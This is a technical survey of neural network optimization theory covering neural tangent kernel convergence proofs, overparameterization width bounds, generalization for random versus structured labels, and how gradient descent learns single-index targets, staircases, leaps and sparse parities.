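The $m$ training inputs have length 1. The weights $w_r$ start as independent standard Gaussians, and each output weight $a_r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Training changes only the $w_r$, but a second theorem covers training both layers. Blum and Rivest's hardness result doesn't apply because it concerns a network of fixed size, and this one is far larger than its training set.

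### A network that is nearly linear in its weights

Write $W$ for all the hidden weights together and $W_0$ for their starting values. If the weights change only a little, then

$$f_W(x) \approx f_{W_0}(x) + \nabla f_{W_0}(x)\cdot(W - W_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, so its squared loss is convex. It is still non-linear in $x$, because the gradient depends on which neurons are active on $x$. The entries of the gradient act as fixed features of the input. Neuron $r$ contributes $a_r x/\sqrt q$ if it is active on $x$, and zero otherwise.

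The inner product of two inputs' features is the neural tangent kernel. For the training inputs, these products form an $m \times m$ matrix $H$. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is $x_i\cdot x_j$ times the fraction of neurons active on both inputs. As the width grows, that fraction approaches a value that depends only on the angle $\theta_{ij}$ between the inputs, and

$$H_{ij} \to \cos\theta_{ij}\;\frac{\pi - \theta_{ij}}{2\pi}.$$

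This matrix controls training. Let $u$ be the list of the network's predictions and $y$ the list of labels. If gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, a version known as gradient flow, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = H\,(y - u).$$

An eigenvector of $H$ is a pattern of errors that $H$ only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. If $H$ stays constant, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ shrinks like $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. So if the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ is positive, every error shrinks toward zero exponentially fast, whatever the labels are.

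### The kernel matrix for two and three points

Two inputs at an angle $\theta$ give a matrix with ½ on the diagonal and $h = \cos\theta\,(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$ off the diagonal. Its smallest eigenvalue is $\tfrac12 - |h|$.

| Angle between the inputs | $h$ | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 |
| 60° | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 30° | 0.361 | 0.139 |
| 10° | 0.465 | 0.035 |
| 1° | 0.497 | 0.0029 |

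For small angles the eigenvalue is close to $\theta/2\pi$, so halving the distance between the inputs roughly halves it. The difference between the errors on the two inputs then shrinks slowly. A network quickly learns the average label of two neighbouring points, but takes about 175 times longer to separate their labels at 1° than at 90°.

Now take three points in a plane, at 0°, 60° and 120°. The matrix is

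$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.167 & -0.083\\ 0.167 & 0.5 & 0.167\\ -0.083 & 0.167 & 0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and its smallest eigenvalue is 0.219, compared with 0.333 for the first two points alone. Adding a point can never raise the smallest eigenvalue, so the closest pair sets a ceiling for the whole training set.

The eigenvalue is always positive if no two inputs are parallel. Suppose some combination of the features were zero, meaning that $\sum_i c_i x_i$, summed over the inputs with $w\cdot x_i \ge 0$, vanished for almost every $w$. When $w$ crosses the plane $w\cdot x_1 = 0$ at a point on none of the other inputs' planes, only the first term changes. The sum jumps by $c_1x_1$, so $c_1$ must be zero. The same argument applies to every other $c_i$.

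"Parallel" includes opposite directions here. Without biases, $f(x) - f(-x)$ is a linear function of $x$, so in $n$ dimensions the network cannot fit arbitrary labels on more than $n$ opposite pairs. In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) avoid this problem by giving every input the same last coordinate, which acts as a bias, so their inputs only have to be distinct.

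A positive smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ does not guarantee polynomial time, because $1/\lambda$ could still be enormous. Allen-Zhu and colleagues raise this objection to a related theorem for deep networks. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, largely answer the objection for one hidden layer. If all inputs have length 1 and every pair is at least $\rho$ from being equal or opposite, the smallest eigenvalue is at least of order $\rho^2/n^3$, up to logarithmic factors. The eigenvalue is at most of the order of the smallest distance between two inputs. These bounds assume nothing about how the data were generated.

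For random points on a sphere, the eigenvalue lies between $m^{-4/(n-1)}$ and $m^{-2/(n-1)}$, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million points, this range is $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-6}$ in three dimensions and 0.58 to 0.76 in 101 dimensions. Random high-dimensional data are therefore well separated.

### Why the weights move too little to change the kernel

At finite width, the matrix starts slightly off its limit and changes whenever a neuron switches on or off for some training input. Du and colleagues show that the starting matrix is within $\lambda/4$ of the limit if the width is of order $(m^2/\lambda^2)\log(m/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. The rest of the proof bounds how much switching can occur during training.

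Each neuron's gradient contains a factor $1/\sqrt q$. As long as the smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda/2$, adding up the whole path shows that no neuron moves further than

$$\frac{\sqrt m\,\|y - u(0)\|}{\sqrt q\,\lambda}.$$

Each neuron in a wider network needs to move less, because many small movements can add up to a large change in the outputs.

A neuron that moves by at most $R$ can switch on input $x_i$ only if its initial weighted sum $w_r \cdot x_i$ was between $-R$ and $R$. For Gaussian weights this has probability at most $0.8R$. Keeping the whole matrix within another $\lambda/4$ then requires $R$ to be of order $\delta\lambda/m^2$. Combining this with the bound on movement gives a width of order

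$$\frac{m^6}{\lambda^4\delta^3}.$$

The weights stay close to their initial values only if the loss falls quickly, and the loss falls quickly only if the weights stay close, so the proof establishes both by contradiction. If some neuron did move by $R$, there would be a first moment when this happened. Until that moment the matrix would be stable and the loss would fall exponentially, so the neuron would have moved by less than $R$, which is a contradiction.

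For ordinary gradient descent with a step size $\eta$ of order $\lambda/m^2$, the result after $k$ steps is

$$\|u_k - y\|^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\Big)^{k}\,\|u_0 - y\|^2.$$

Reaching a training loss of $\varepsilon$ takes about $(m^2/\lambda^2)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, up to a logarithmic factor for the initial loss.

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, checked a version of this proof in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The checked version covers gradient flow with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation. The version first submitted for review assumed the bound on each neuron's movement, which the final version proves. The theorem's explicit constants show how far it is from practice. For 16 random inputs in eight dimensions, about $2\times10^8$ neurons make the initial kernel accurate enough, but keeping it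 stable takes more than $2\times10^{15}$.

The predicted speed is also pessimistic, because the bound is calculated as if all the error lay along the eigenvector where it shrinks most slowly. Training fits labels faster when they lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) is an attempt to derive a bound that matches the observed training curves.

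### Width requirements since 2018

Allen-Zhu and colleagues extended the guarantee to networks with $L$ layers. The width and the number of steps are polynomial in $m$, $L$ and $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is now the smallest distance between two inputs. Much of their proof is devoted to preventing errors from growing exponentially with depth, as they would in a simple layer-by-layer estimate. The theorem also covers stochastic gradient descent, convolutional networks and residual networks. They did not try to keep the exponents in these polynomials small. In *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, Zou and Gu (2019) mention earlier requirements as high as $m^{24}$ and give a milder one.

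Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, states that Zou and Gu require $m^8$ neurons in every layer, and gives a proof that needs only one wide layer. The tangent kernel is a sum of one matrix per layer, and adding any of these matrices cannot lower the sum's smallest eigenvalue. Nguyen uses only the output layer's matrix, which depends on the last hidden layer's outputs and not on which neurons switch. This makes the proof much simpler, but it relies on the output weights to fit the data and only has to show that changes in the other layers don't prevent this.

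For one hidden layer and smooth activations, the guarantee in *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) requires more than roughly $m^2$ parameters. *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) proves that about $m^{1.25}$ ReLU neurons are enough under strong assumptions about the input distribution.

*Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) requires only about $m$ parameters between the last two hidden layers, up to logarithmic factors. Two layers of about $\sqrt m$ neurons each have about $m$ connections between them. Fitting $m$ arbitrary numbers generally takes at least about $m$ parameters, so no theorem of this kind can require far fewer.

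However, the conditions are stricter than those of the early theorems. Bombari and colleagues assume random inputs and a smooth activation, and no layer may be much wider than the one before. The input dimension must therefore be larger than about $\sqrt m$. The initial weights are also unusual. Each neuron in the last hidden layer has a twin with the opposite output weight, which makes the initial output zero, and the variance of the output weights is $n^3m^2$ times the usual value. Large output weights allow the network to fit the labels with small changes to its other weights.

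| Source | Network | Neurons required | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | $m^6/\lambda^4$ | No two parallel |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | Polynomial in $m$, $L$ and $1/\rho$ in every layer | Distance at least $\rho$ apart |
| Nguyen | Deep, ReLU | $m$ in one layer for special initial weights, about $m^3$ for random ones | Random, for the $m^3$ result |
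| *Improved Overparametrization Bounds* | One hidden layer, ReLU | $m^{1.25}$ | Random |
| Bombari and colleagues | Deep, smooth activation | $\sqrt m$ in each of the last two hidden layers | Random, dimension above $\sqrt m$ |

### Why random labels are no obstacle

None of these proofs uses any relation between the inputs and the labels. Du and colleagues tested their theorem on 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions with random Gaussian labels. Wider networks converged faster, their weights moved less, and their neurons switched on or off less often. Random labels can't be predicted from the inputs, so a training guarantee that covers them cannot by itself be a learning guarantee.

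A very wide network that starts with zero output ends up close to the function

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\,K(x, x_i), \qquad c = H^{-1}y,$$

where $K$ is the tangent kernel. This function fits the labels with the smallest possible change to the weights of the linearised network, and the squared length of that change is $y^\top H^{-1}y$. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, use this number to bound the error on new data. For a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction does, the expected loss is at most about

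$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{m}},$$

plus a term that shrinks as $m$ grows.

For random labels of $\pm1$, the average of $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is the sum of the inverse eigenvalues of $H$. The eigenvalues add up to $m/2$, so their inverses add up to at least $2m$. The bound is then about 2 or more, which is too large to be informative, as it should be for random labels.

A linear target $\beta\cdot x$ is much easier to learn. Moving every neuron's weights by $2a_r\beta/\sqrt q$ changes the output by almost exactly $\beta\cdot x$, since half of the neurons are active on any input. The squared length of this change in the weights is $4\|\beta\|^2$, regardless of the number of examples. In $n$ dimensions, $\beta$ must have length about $\sqrt n$ for typical labels to have size 1, so the bound becomes $\sqrt{8n/m}$, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 80,000 examples.

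Arora and colleagues prove similar bounds for even powers of $\beta\cdot x$, but the number of examples grows like $n^p$ for the $p$th power. This network cannot compute cubes of $\beta\cdot x$ because its output is a linear function plus an even one. Daniely's earlier theorem, in *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network* (2017), uses a different kernel, made from the outputs of the random last hidden layer. It shows that a network trained by stochastic gradient descent predicts about as well as the best function that this kernel can express with moderate weights.

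Classification needs less width than fitting exact numbers. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, measure the margin by which the tangent kernel separates the two classes. If this margin stays fixed, a width polylogarithmic in $m$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$ is enough for an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on new data. Training takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples and $1/\varepsilon$ steps of gradient descent, ignoring logarithms. The margin can be large for true labels but not for random ones, so the condition excludes data whose labels cannot be predicted.

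### Linearly separable data

Gradient descent can learn without a wide network or a stable kernel if a single plane separates the two classes with a margin. Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017) prove this in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*. They use the leaky ReLU activation, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope $\alpha > 0$ instead of setting them to zero. Half of the output weights are fixed at $1/\sqrt q$ and half at $-1/\sqrt q$.

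Suppose inputs have length at most 1, labels are $\pm1$, and some $w^*$ satisfies $y\,(w^*\cdot x) \ge 1$ on every example. With the hinge loss, stochastic gradient descent changes the weights only when $y f(x) < 1$. Let $W$ be the hidden weights, and let $W^*$ be a solution that gives $w^*$ to each positive neuron and $-w^*$ to each negative one. Every update raises $W\cdot W^*$ by at least $\eta\alpha\sqrt q$, because even an inactive neuron has slope $\alpha$. It raises $\|W\|^2$ by at most $2\eta + \eta^2$.

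After $T$ updates, the inner product has grown in proportion to $T$ but the length of $W$ only in proportion to $\sqrt T$. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the updates must stop. If all hidden weights start at zero, this gives

$$T \le \frac{\|w^*\|^2}{\alpha^2}\Big(1 + \frac2\eta\Big).$$

The width cancels out of the bound, so with $\|w^*\| = 10$, $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and $\eta = 1$, the network makes at most 1,200 updates regardless of its width.

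The final network depends only on the examples that caused an update, so a standard argument also bounds its error rate on new data by order $(T\log m)/m$. The theorem therefore shows that a network with far more parameters than examples can still generalize when trained by gradient descent. It does not show any advantage of networks, because a single linear neuron could learn the same data. The bound becomes infinite for the ordinary ReLU, with $\alpha = 0$, because a neuron that is inactive on every example receives no gradient.

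### What a fixed kernel cannot learn efficiently

The kernel's features do not depend on the target, which limits what it can learn from a given number of examples. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Zhong, 2020) studies the linearised network on random inputs from a sphere. This network can fit arbitrary labels once it has slightly more parameters than examples, but its predictions are close to those of a polynomial of degree $\ell$ if the number of examples lies well between $n^\ell$ and $n^{\ell+1}$.

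In one experiment, the inputs had 20 dimensions and the target depended on a single direction. Terms of degree 1, 2 and 4 contributed 40%, 40% and 20% of its variance. According to the theory, the model does not learn the degree-4 term until the number of examples approaches $20^4 = 160{,}000$, however wide the network is. The target's dependence on a single direction does not reduce this number, because the kernel treats all directions alike.

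Parities give a lower bound for every fixed kernel. Let the inputs be $n$ random bits. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of the $m$ functions $K(\cdot,x_i)$, and the labels affect only the weights. There are $N = n(n-1)/2$ parities of two bits, all uncorrelated with one another. A space of $m$ functions can express some fraction of each parity's variance. By Bessel's inequality, these fractions add up to at most $m$, so their average is at most $m/N$. Permuting the input positions does not change the tangent kernel, so this average also applies to any particular pair.

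With 1,000 bits, $N$ is 499,500, and the kernel needs about 250,000 examples to explain half the variance. For a parity of ten bits, the same argument gives about $1.3\times10^{23}$ examples. Widening the network does not reduce these numbers as long as its features stay fixed.

Networks whose features change during training can learn two-bit parities from fewer examples than the kernel. Glasgow (2023) proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* that stochastic gradient descent on both layers of a ReLU network learns such a parity from about $n$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. During training, some neurons turn towards the two relevant bits. Their output weights grow at the same time, so they come to dominate the output even if they are few. The kernel cannot make this adjustment, so it needs on the order of $n^2$ examples.

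### Training guarantees outside the kernel regime

Some recent work relaxes the kernel argument. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) requires the smallest eigenvalue to be bounded below only in a local region of weight space. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) goes further and allows the weights to move far from their starting values. It needs only one wide block near the output, and its step size does not have to shrink with the width. But it proves only that gradient descent gets close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. It separately proves that exact stationary points outside an exceptional set are global minima, but this does not guarantee that training reaches a global minimum.

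In *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) prove that gradient flow on both layers of a ReLU network converges to zero loss when the inputs are nearly orthogonal. For $m$ training examples and a failure probability of $\delta$, a width of $4\ln(m/\delta)$ is enough, which is only 47 neurons for 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$. The theorem allows large or small initial weights, so it does not depend on the network being nearly linear.

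The proof tracks each example separately instead of analyzing the whole kernel matrix. An example's error can shrink as long as some neuron is active on it and has an output weight with the same sign as the label. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability ¼, so a number of neurons proportional to $\log m$ covers all the examples at the start. Each output weight must start at least as large in magnitude as the norm of its neuron's hidden weight vector, which prevents the output weight from changing sign. Because the examples are nearly orthogonal, fitting one does not deactivate the last useful neuron for another.

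If the examples are strongly correlated, all the neurons can align in the same direction early in training, and the network may never fit the data. For $m$ random inputs, the theorem avoids this by requiring a dimension of order $m^2$, or about a million for 1,000 examples if the constant is 1. It is not known whether a dimension of order $m$ is enough. The labels are again arbitrary apart from being bounded and non-zero, so this theorem also guarantees only that the network fits the training data, not that it predicts well on new data.

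## Fully connected networks on targets that depend on few directions

A network whose weights move far from their starting values can, unlike a kernel method, benefit greatly when the target depends on only a few directions of the input. Once the weights of its hidden neurons align with those directions, the remaining problem has only a few dimensions, however many the input has. Training time therefore depends mainly on how long the alignment takes.

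In the simplest case, the target depends on one direction. The input $x$ consists of $n$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the label is $y = f(w^*\cdot x)$, where $w^*$ is an unknown vector of length 1 and $f$ is a function of one variable. Statisticians call this a single-index model. If a neuron's weight vector $w$ also has length 1, its overlap with the hidden direction is $c = w\cdot w^*$, the cosine of the angle between them. With random initial weights, $c$ starts at about $\pm 1/\sqrt n$, or $\pm 0.03$ for $n = 1{,}000$, and training has to bring it close to 1.

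### Hermite polynomials and the information exponent

The Hermite polynomials are a sequence with one polynomial of each degree:

$$h_0 = 1,\qquad h_1 = z,\qquad h_2 = \frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_3 = \frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6},\;\dots$$

For a standard Gaussian $z$, different Hermite polynomials $h_j(z)$ are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. Any $f$ with finite variance can be written as a sum $\sum_j u_j h_j$ with coefficients $u_j = \mathbb E[f(z)h_j(z)]$. If the unit vectors $w$ and $w^*$ have inner product $c$, then $\mathbb E[h_i(w\cdot x)\,h_j(w^*\cdot x)]$ is $c^j$ when $i = j$ and zero otherwise.

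Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, train a single neuron $f(w\cdot x)$ that already has the right activation. Expanding the square gives the population loss

$$L = 2\sum_{j\ge1} u_j^2\,(1 - c^j).$$

The information exponent $k$ is the lowest degree $j \ge 1$ with $u_j \ne 0$. When $c$ is small, the loss differs from its value at $c=0$ by about $2u_k^2c^k$, and the slope that gradient descent follows is proportional to $c^{k-1}$. At random weights, $c$ is about $n^{-1/2}$, so the difference in loss is of order $n^{-k/2}$ and the slope is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$.

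A small change in the target can change the exponent. The cube $z^3$ equals $\sqrt6\,h_3 + 3h_1$, so its exponent is 1. Subtracting $3z$ removes the linear part and raises the exponent to 3. The table gives the slope at a typical starting overlap for $n = 1{,}000$, and the number of examples needed, ignoring constants and further logarithms.

| Target | Loss | Exponent | Slope at the start | Examples |
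|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z^3$ | $18(1-c) + 12(1-c^3)$ | 1 | 18 | $n = 1{,}000$ |
| $z^2$ | $4(1-c^2)$ | 2 | 0.25 | $n\log n \approx 7{,}000$ |
| $z^3-3z$ | $12(1-c^3)$ | 3 | 0.036 | $n^2 = 1{,}000{,}000$ |

For exponents $k \ge 3$, the general bound of $n^{k-1}$ examples comes from balancing the growth of the overlap $c$ against gradient noise. Stochastic gradient descent with step size $\delta/n$ raises $c$ by about $(\delta/n)c^{k-1}$ per example. Doubling $c$ from its starting value of $n^{-1/2}$ therefore takes about $n^{k/2}/\delta$ examples, and later doublings are faster. The noise in the individual gradients adds up to about $\delta\sqrt T/n$ after $T$ examples and must stay below the starting overlap, which limits $\delta$ to about $\sqrt{n/T}$. Substituting this limit into $T = n^{k/2}/\delta$ gives $T = n^{k-1}$.

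Ben Arous and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough, up to a factor of $(\log n)^2$, and that far fewer are not enough for step sizes in the range above. For any bounded step size, their argument gives only the weaker lower bound $n^{k/2}$. When the exponent is at least 2, training uses nearly all the examples to reach a noticeable overlap. Going from there to nearly perfect overlap takes only order $n$ examples, whatever the exponent. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, they used 300,000 examples for $z^2$ and 90 million for $z^3-3z$. Both runs converged quickly when started at an overlap of 0.5.

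The algorithm uses each example once and rescales the weights to length 1 after every step. The theorem assumes a positive starting overlap. For an even exponent this is not a real restriction, because $w^*$ and $-w^*$ are equally good at the start of training. For an odd exponent, the guarantee covers only half of random starts. In that case, a neuron that starts with negative overlap moves towards $c = 0$, where the slope vanishes if the exponent is 3 or more. If the exponent is 1, the slope there is not zero, so the neuron can continue to positive overlap.

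A neuron's activation $g$ usually differs from the target's activation $f$. The part of the loss that depends on $c$ is then $-2\sum_j u_j(f)\,u_j(g)\,c^j$. If $f = z^2-1$ and $g = z$, this sum is zero and the neuron moves at random. If the first non-zero product $u_j(f)\,u_j(g)$ is negative, training pushes the neuron back towards $c = 0$. A network therefore needs an activation with non-zero coefficients at the relevant degrees of the target, and output weights of both signs so that training pushes some neurons away from $c = 0$.

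### Staircases

When the target depends on several directions, finding one can make the next easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, study this effect with uniformly random bits and a target that depends on a few of them. They compare

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1x_2x_3.$$

Both targets depend on three bits, and any method with fixed features needs on the order of $n^3$ examples to learn either one. A fully connected network learns the first target from on the order of $n$ examples, but it does not learn the second from that many.

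The reason is visible in the gradient for a single neuron. While the network's output is still small, the weight on bit $i$ changes at a rate proportional to

$$\mathbb E\big[f(x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x_i\big].$$

Suppose the weights on the three relevant bits start at zero. Then $\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ does not depend on those bits, so the rate is non-zero only for $x_1$, the only bit that correlates with the first target on its own. As $w_1$ grows, $\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ begins to vary with $x_1$, so the term $x_1x_2$ produces a gradient for $w_2$ of size $w_1$. Once $w_1$ and $w_2$ have grown, the last term produces a gradient for $w_3$ of size $w_1w_2$. If all the constants are 1, the three weights grow like $t$, $t^2/2$ and $t^4/8$.

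When the target is $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, the gradient for each of the three weights is the product of the other two. If all three start at zero, none of them changes. In a real network they start at about $1/\sqrt n$, so the gradient has size $1/n$ and the weights take much longer than order $n$ steps to move away from zero.

The general condition is the merged-staircase property. A target written as a sum of products of bits has this property if the products can be ordered so that each contains at most one bit that no earlier product contains. For example, $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ has the property, but $x_1+x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ does not, because $x_3x_4$ introduces two new bits in any ordering.

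Abbe and colleagues prove that this property is necessary for learning from order $n$ examples with a very wide network whose output is the average of its neurons. It is also sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. The exceptions have symmetries. For example, swapping bits 1 and 3 with bits 2 and 4, respectively, leaves $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_4$ unchanged, so in the limit of long inputs every neuron keeps $w_1 = w_2$ and $w_3 = w_4$. The network then cannot distinguish $x_1x_3$ from $x_2x_3$. Changing the coefficients slightly removes the symmetry.

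The sufficiency proof is for a network whose hidden layer is trained first and then its output layer. It also uses an unusual activation, a polynomial of degree $2^{8P}$ for a target with $P$ relevant bits, which is over 16 million for three bits. For simple staircases such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, any sufficiently smooth activation with the necessary non-zero derivatives at zero works. In a simulation with 100 bits, 100 neurons and a sigmoid activation, a network with both layers trained together, as in ordinary training, learned the four terms of a longer staircase one after another.

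### Leaps

A target that is missing steps of a staircase can still be learned, but more slowly. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the gap by the target's leap. This is the largest number of new bits that any product adds when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for a staircase, 3 for $x_1x_2x_3$, and 4 for $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7$, where the last product adds four bits.

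They conjecture that online stochastic gradient descent needs about $n^{\text{leap}-1}$ steps, or $n$ if the leap is 1. With Gaussian inputs, products of Hermite polynomials replace products of bits, and a new direction counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial. The target $h_k(w^*\cdot x)$ has leap $k$, equal to its information exponent. For six relevant bits out of 1,000, the conjecture gives the following numbers, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

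| Target | Leap | Fixed features | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2\cdots x_6$ | 6 | $10^{18}$ | $10^{15}$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2\cdots x_6$ | 3 | $10^{18}$ | $10^{6}$ |
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_6$ | 1 | $10^{18}$ | $10^{3}$ |

Adding one intermediate term to the target cuts the estimate by a factor of a billion without changing the number of relevant bits.

Abbe and colleagues prove the conjecture for Gaussian inputs and nested products in which each new term has a leap of at least 2, provided the relevant directions are coordinates of the input. Their proof again trains one layer at a time. While the output layer is frozen, the network does not fit the target, so the hidden weights keep growing even after they align with the right coordinates. The training procedure therefore caps the large weights and rescales the small ones at every step.

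Their experiments needed no such correction. A network with 300 sigmoid neurons and 100-bit inputs learned

$$x_1 + x_1\cdots x_5 + x_1\cdots x_9 + x_1\cdots x_{14}$$

with both layers trained together at a constant step size. The loss fell in four drops separated by long plateaus. The first term took roughly $n$ steps, the next two took about $n^3$ each and the last took about $n^4$, as their leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5 predict.

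### Sparse parities

A parity of $k$ bits is a single product, so its leap is $k$, the largest possible for that many bits. The number of examples needed is superpolynomial in $n$ if $k$ grows with $n$, which is why a fully connected network fails on parities of $\log_2 n$ consecutive bits. For a fixed $k$, the number is polynomial in $n$, though large. A two-bit parity needs only about $n$ examples, which agrees with Glasgow's theorem on such parities.

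Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) show in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* how the first gradient reveals the relevant bits. A ReLU neuron with every weight equal to 1 is active when at least half of the bits are $+1$, so a majority vote of the bits determines whether it is active. Up to its sign, the gradient for bit $i$ is the correlation between this vote and the parity multiplied by $x_i$. If bit $i$ is relevant, multiplying by $x_i$ removes it from the parity and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits. Otherwise, multiplying by $x_i$ gives a product of $k+1$ bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with short products than with long ones, so the relevant bits have larger gradients.

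For a parity of $k=4$ bits out of $n=1{,}001$, the gradient is about $1.3\times10^{-5}$ for a relevant bit and $4\times10^{-8}$ for any other. The difference shrinks like $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so estimating the gradients accurately enough to tell them apart takes about $n^{k-1}$ examples, or a billion here, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The full theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, trained with the hinge loss. For an even $k$ and a much larger odd $n$, a width of order $2^k k\log(k/\varepsilon)$, which does not grow with $n$, is enough to reach an expected loss of $\varepsilon$. However, the initial weights are specially chosen signs, and every step uses a batch of about $n^k$ examples, which is large enough for a single step to identify the bits.

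Ordinary training worked under much broader conditions. Barak and colleagues tested parities of two to four bits in inputs of 10 to 30 bits, using 15 network configurations, three kinds of initial weights, three loss functions and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, there was a learning rate at which at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. Accuracy usually stayed at chance level for a long time, then improved suddenly.

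Two observations count against the idea that training searches at random until it gets lucky. The weights moved steadily during the plateau, and none of a million runs succeeded almost immediately, whereas some would have under a random search. To explain the plateau, Barak and colleagues analyse a simpler model that multiplies $k$ linear functions, each applied to its own block of bits containing one relevant bit. If all the relevant weights start at the same value, that shared value $v$ grows at the rate $v^{k-1}$, as it does for a hidden direction with information exponent $k$. Growth is slow at first and then very fast. With three or more blocks, the model spends almost all of its training time with an error rate of at least 49%.

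Depth can matter here too. In further experiments by Barak and colleagues, a deeper network with polynomial activations learned parities almost perfectly when all its layers were trained together, while layerwise training did no better than guessing in the same setting.

### Biased inputs that make parities easy

All of these requirements depend on the bits being uniform. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) changes the input distribution so that parities of a growing number of bits become learnable in polynomial time. The number $k$ of relevant bits is odd. Half of the examples are uniformly random. In the other half, the relevant bits are all $+1$ or all $-1$, with equal probability, while the irrelevant bits remain random.

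In this second half, each relevant bit equals the product of all the relevant bits, so it agrees with the label in 75% of all examples, compared with 50% for an irrelevant bit. The first gradient step picks out the relevant bits, and many neurons then compute a function of their sum. The sum determines the parity, so the output layer can combine these neurons to compute it.

A linear method on fixed features does not benefit comparably, because it still has to represent an unknown parity on the uniform half. Daniely and Malach prove that this requires either a number of features exponential in $k$ or exponentially large weights.

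The guarantee is for full gradient descent on the population loss, with random weights drawn from $\{-1,0,1\}$ and neurons in pairs whose initial outputs cancel. After enough steps, two terms dominate the error bound. With $q$ pairs of neurons, one is of order $k^8/\sqrt q$ and the other is of order $qk/\sqrt n$. The first shrinks as the network gets wider but the second grows, so widening the network does not make the bound arbitrarily small, a limitation that *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) points out. Choosing the best width gives a bound of about $k^{17/3}/n^{1/6}$, which is small only if $k$ is well below $n^{1/34}$. $k$ can still grow with $n$, but only for enormous inputs.

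### Transforming the labels

With the squared loss, a gradient step on fresh examples uses the label only by multiplying it with a function of the input. When the target depends on a single direction, algorithms restricted to such correlations need either at least about $n^{k/2}$ examples, where $k$ is the information exponent, or exponentially many queries. Plain stochastic gradient descent needs $n^{k-1}$ examples. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) cite two ways to close this gap in polynomial time: smoothing the loss surface and training a wide three-layer network (two hidden layers).

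Using the labels differently can do far better. Take the target $y = z^3 - 3z$, with $z = w^*\cdot x$ and information exponent 3. Since

$$z^3 - 3z - 2 = (z+1)^2(z-2),$$

a label above 2 occurs only when $z$ is above 2. Replace each label by 1 if it exceeds 2 and by 0 otherwise. The new label correlates directly with $z$, so its information exponent is 1.

Averaging all the inputs with labels above 2 finds the direction even without a network. In 1,000 dimensions, 44,000 examples contain about 1,000 such inputs. Their average has a component of about 2.4 along $w^*$ and a random part of length about 1, so its overlap with $w^*$ is 0.92.

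Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent $k^*$ as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. Equivalently, it is the lowest degree $k \ge 1$ for which the average of $h_k(z)$ depends on the label. Polynomial targets have a generative exponent of 2 if they are even and 1 otherwise, as *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarizes. An even target cannot have exponent 1 because $z$ and $-z$ give the same label.

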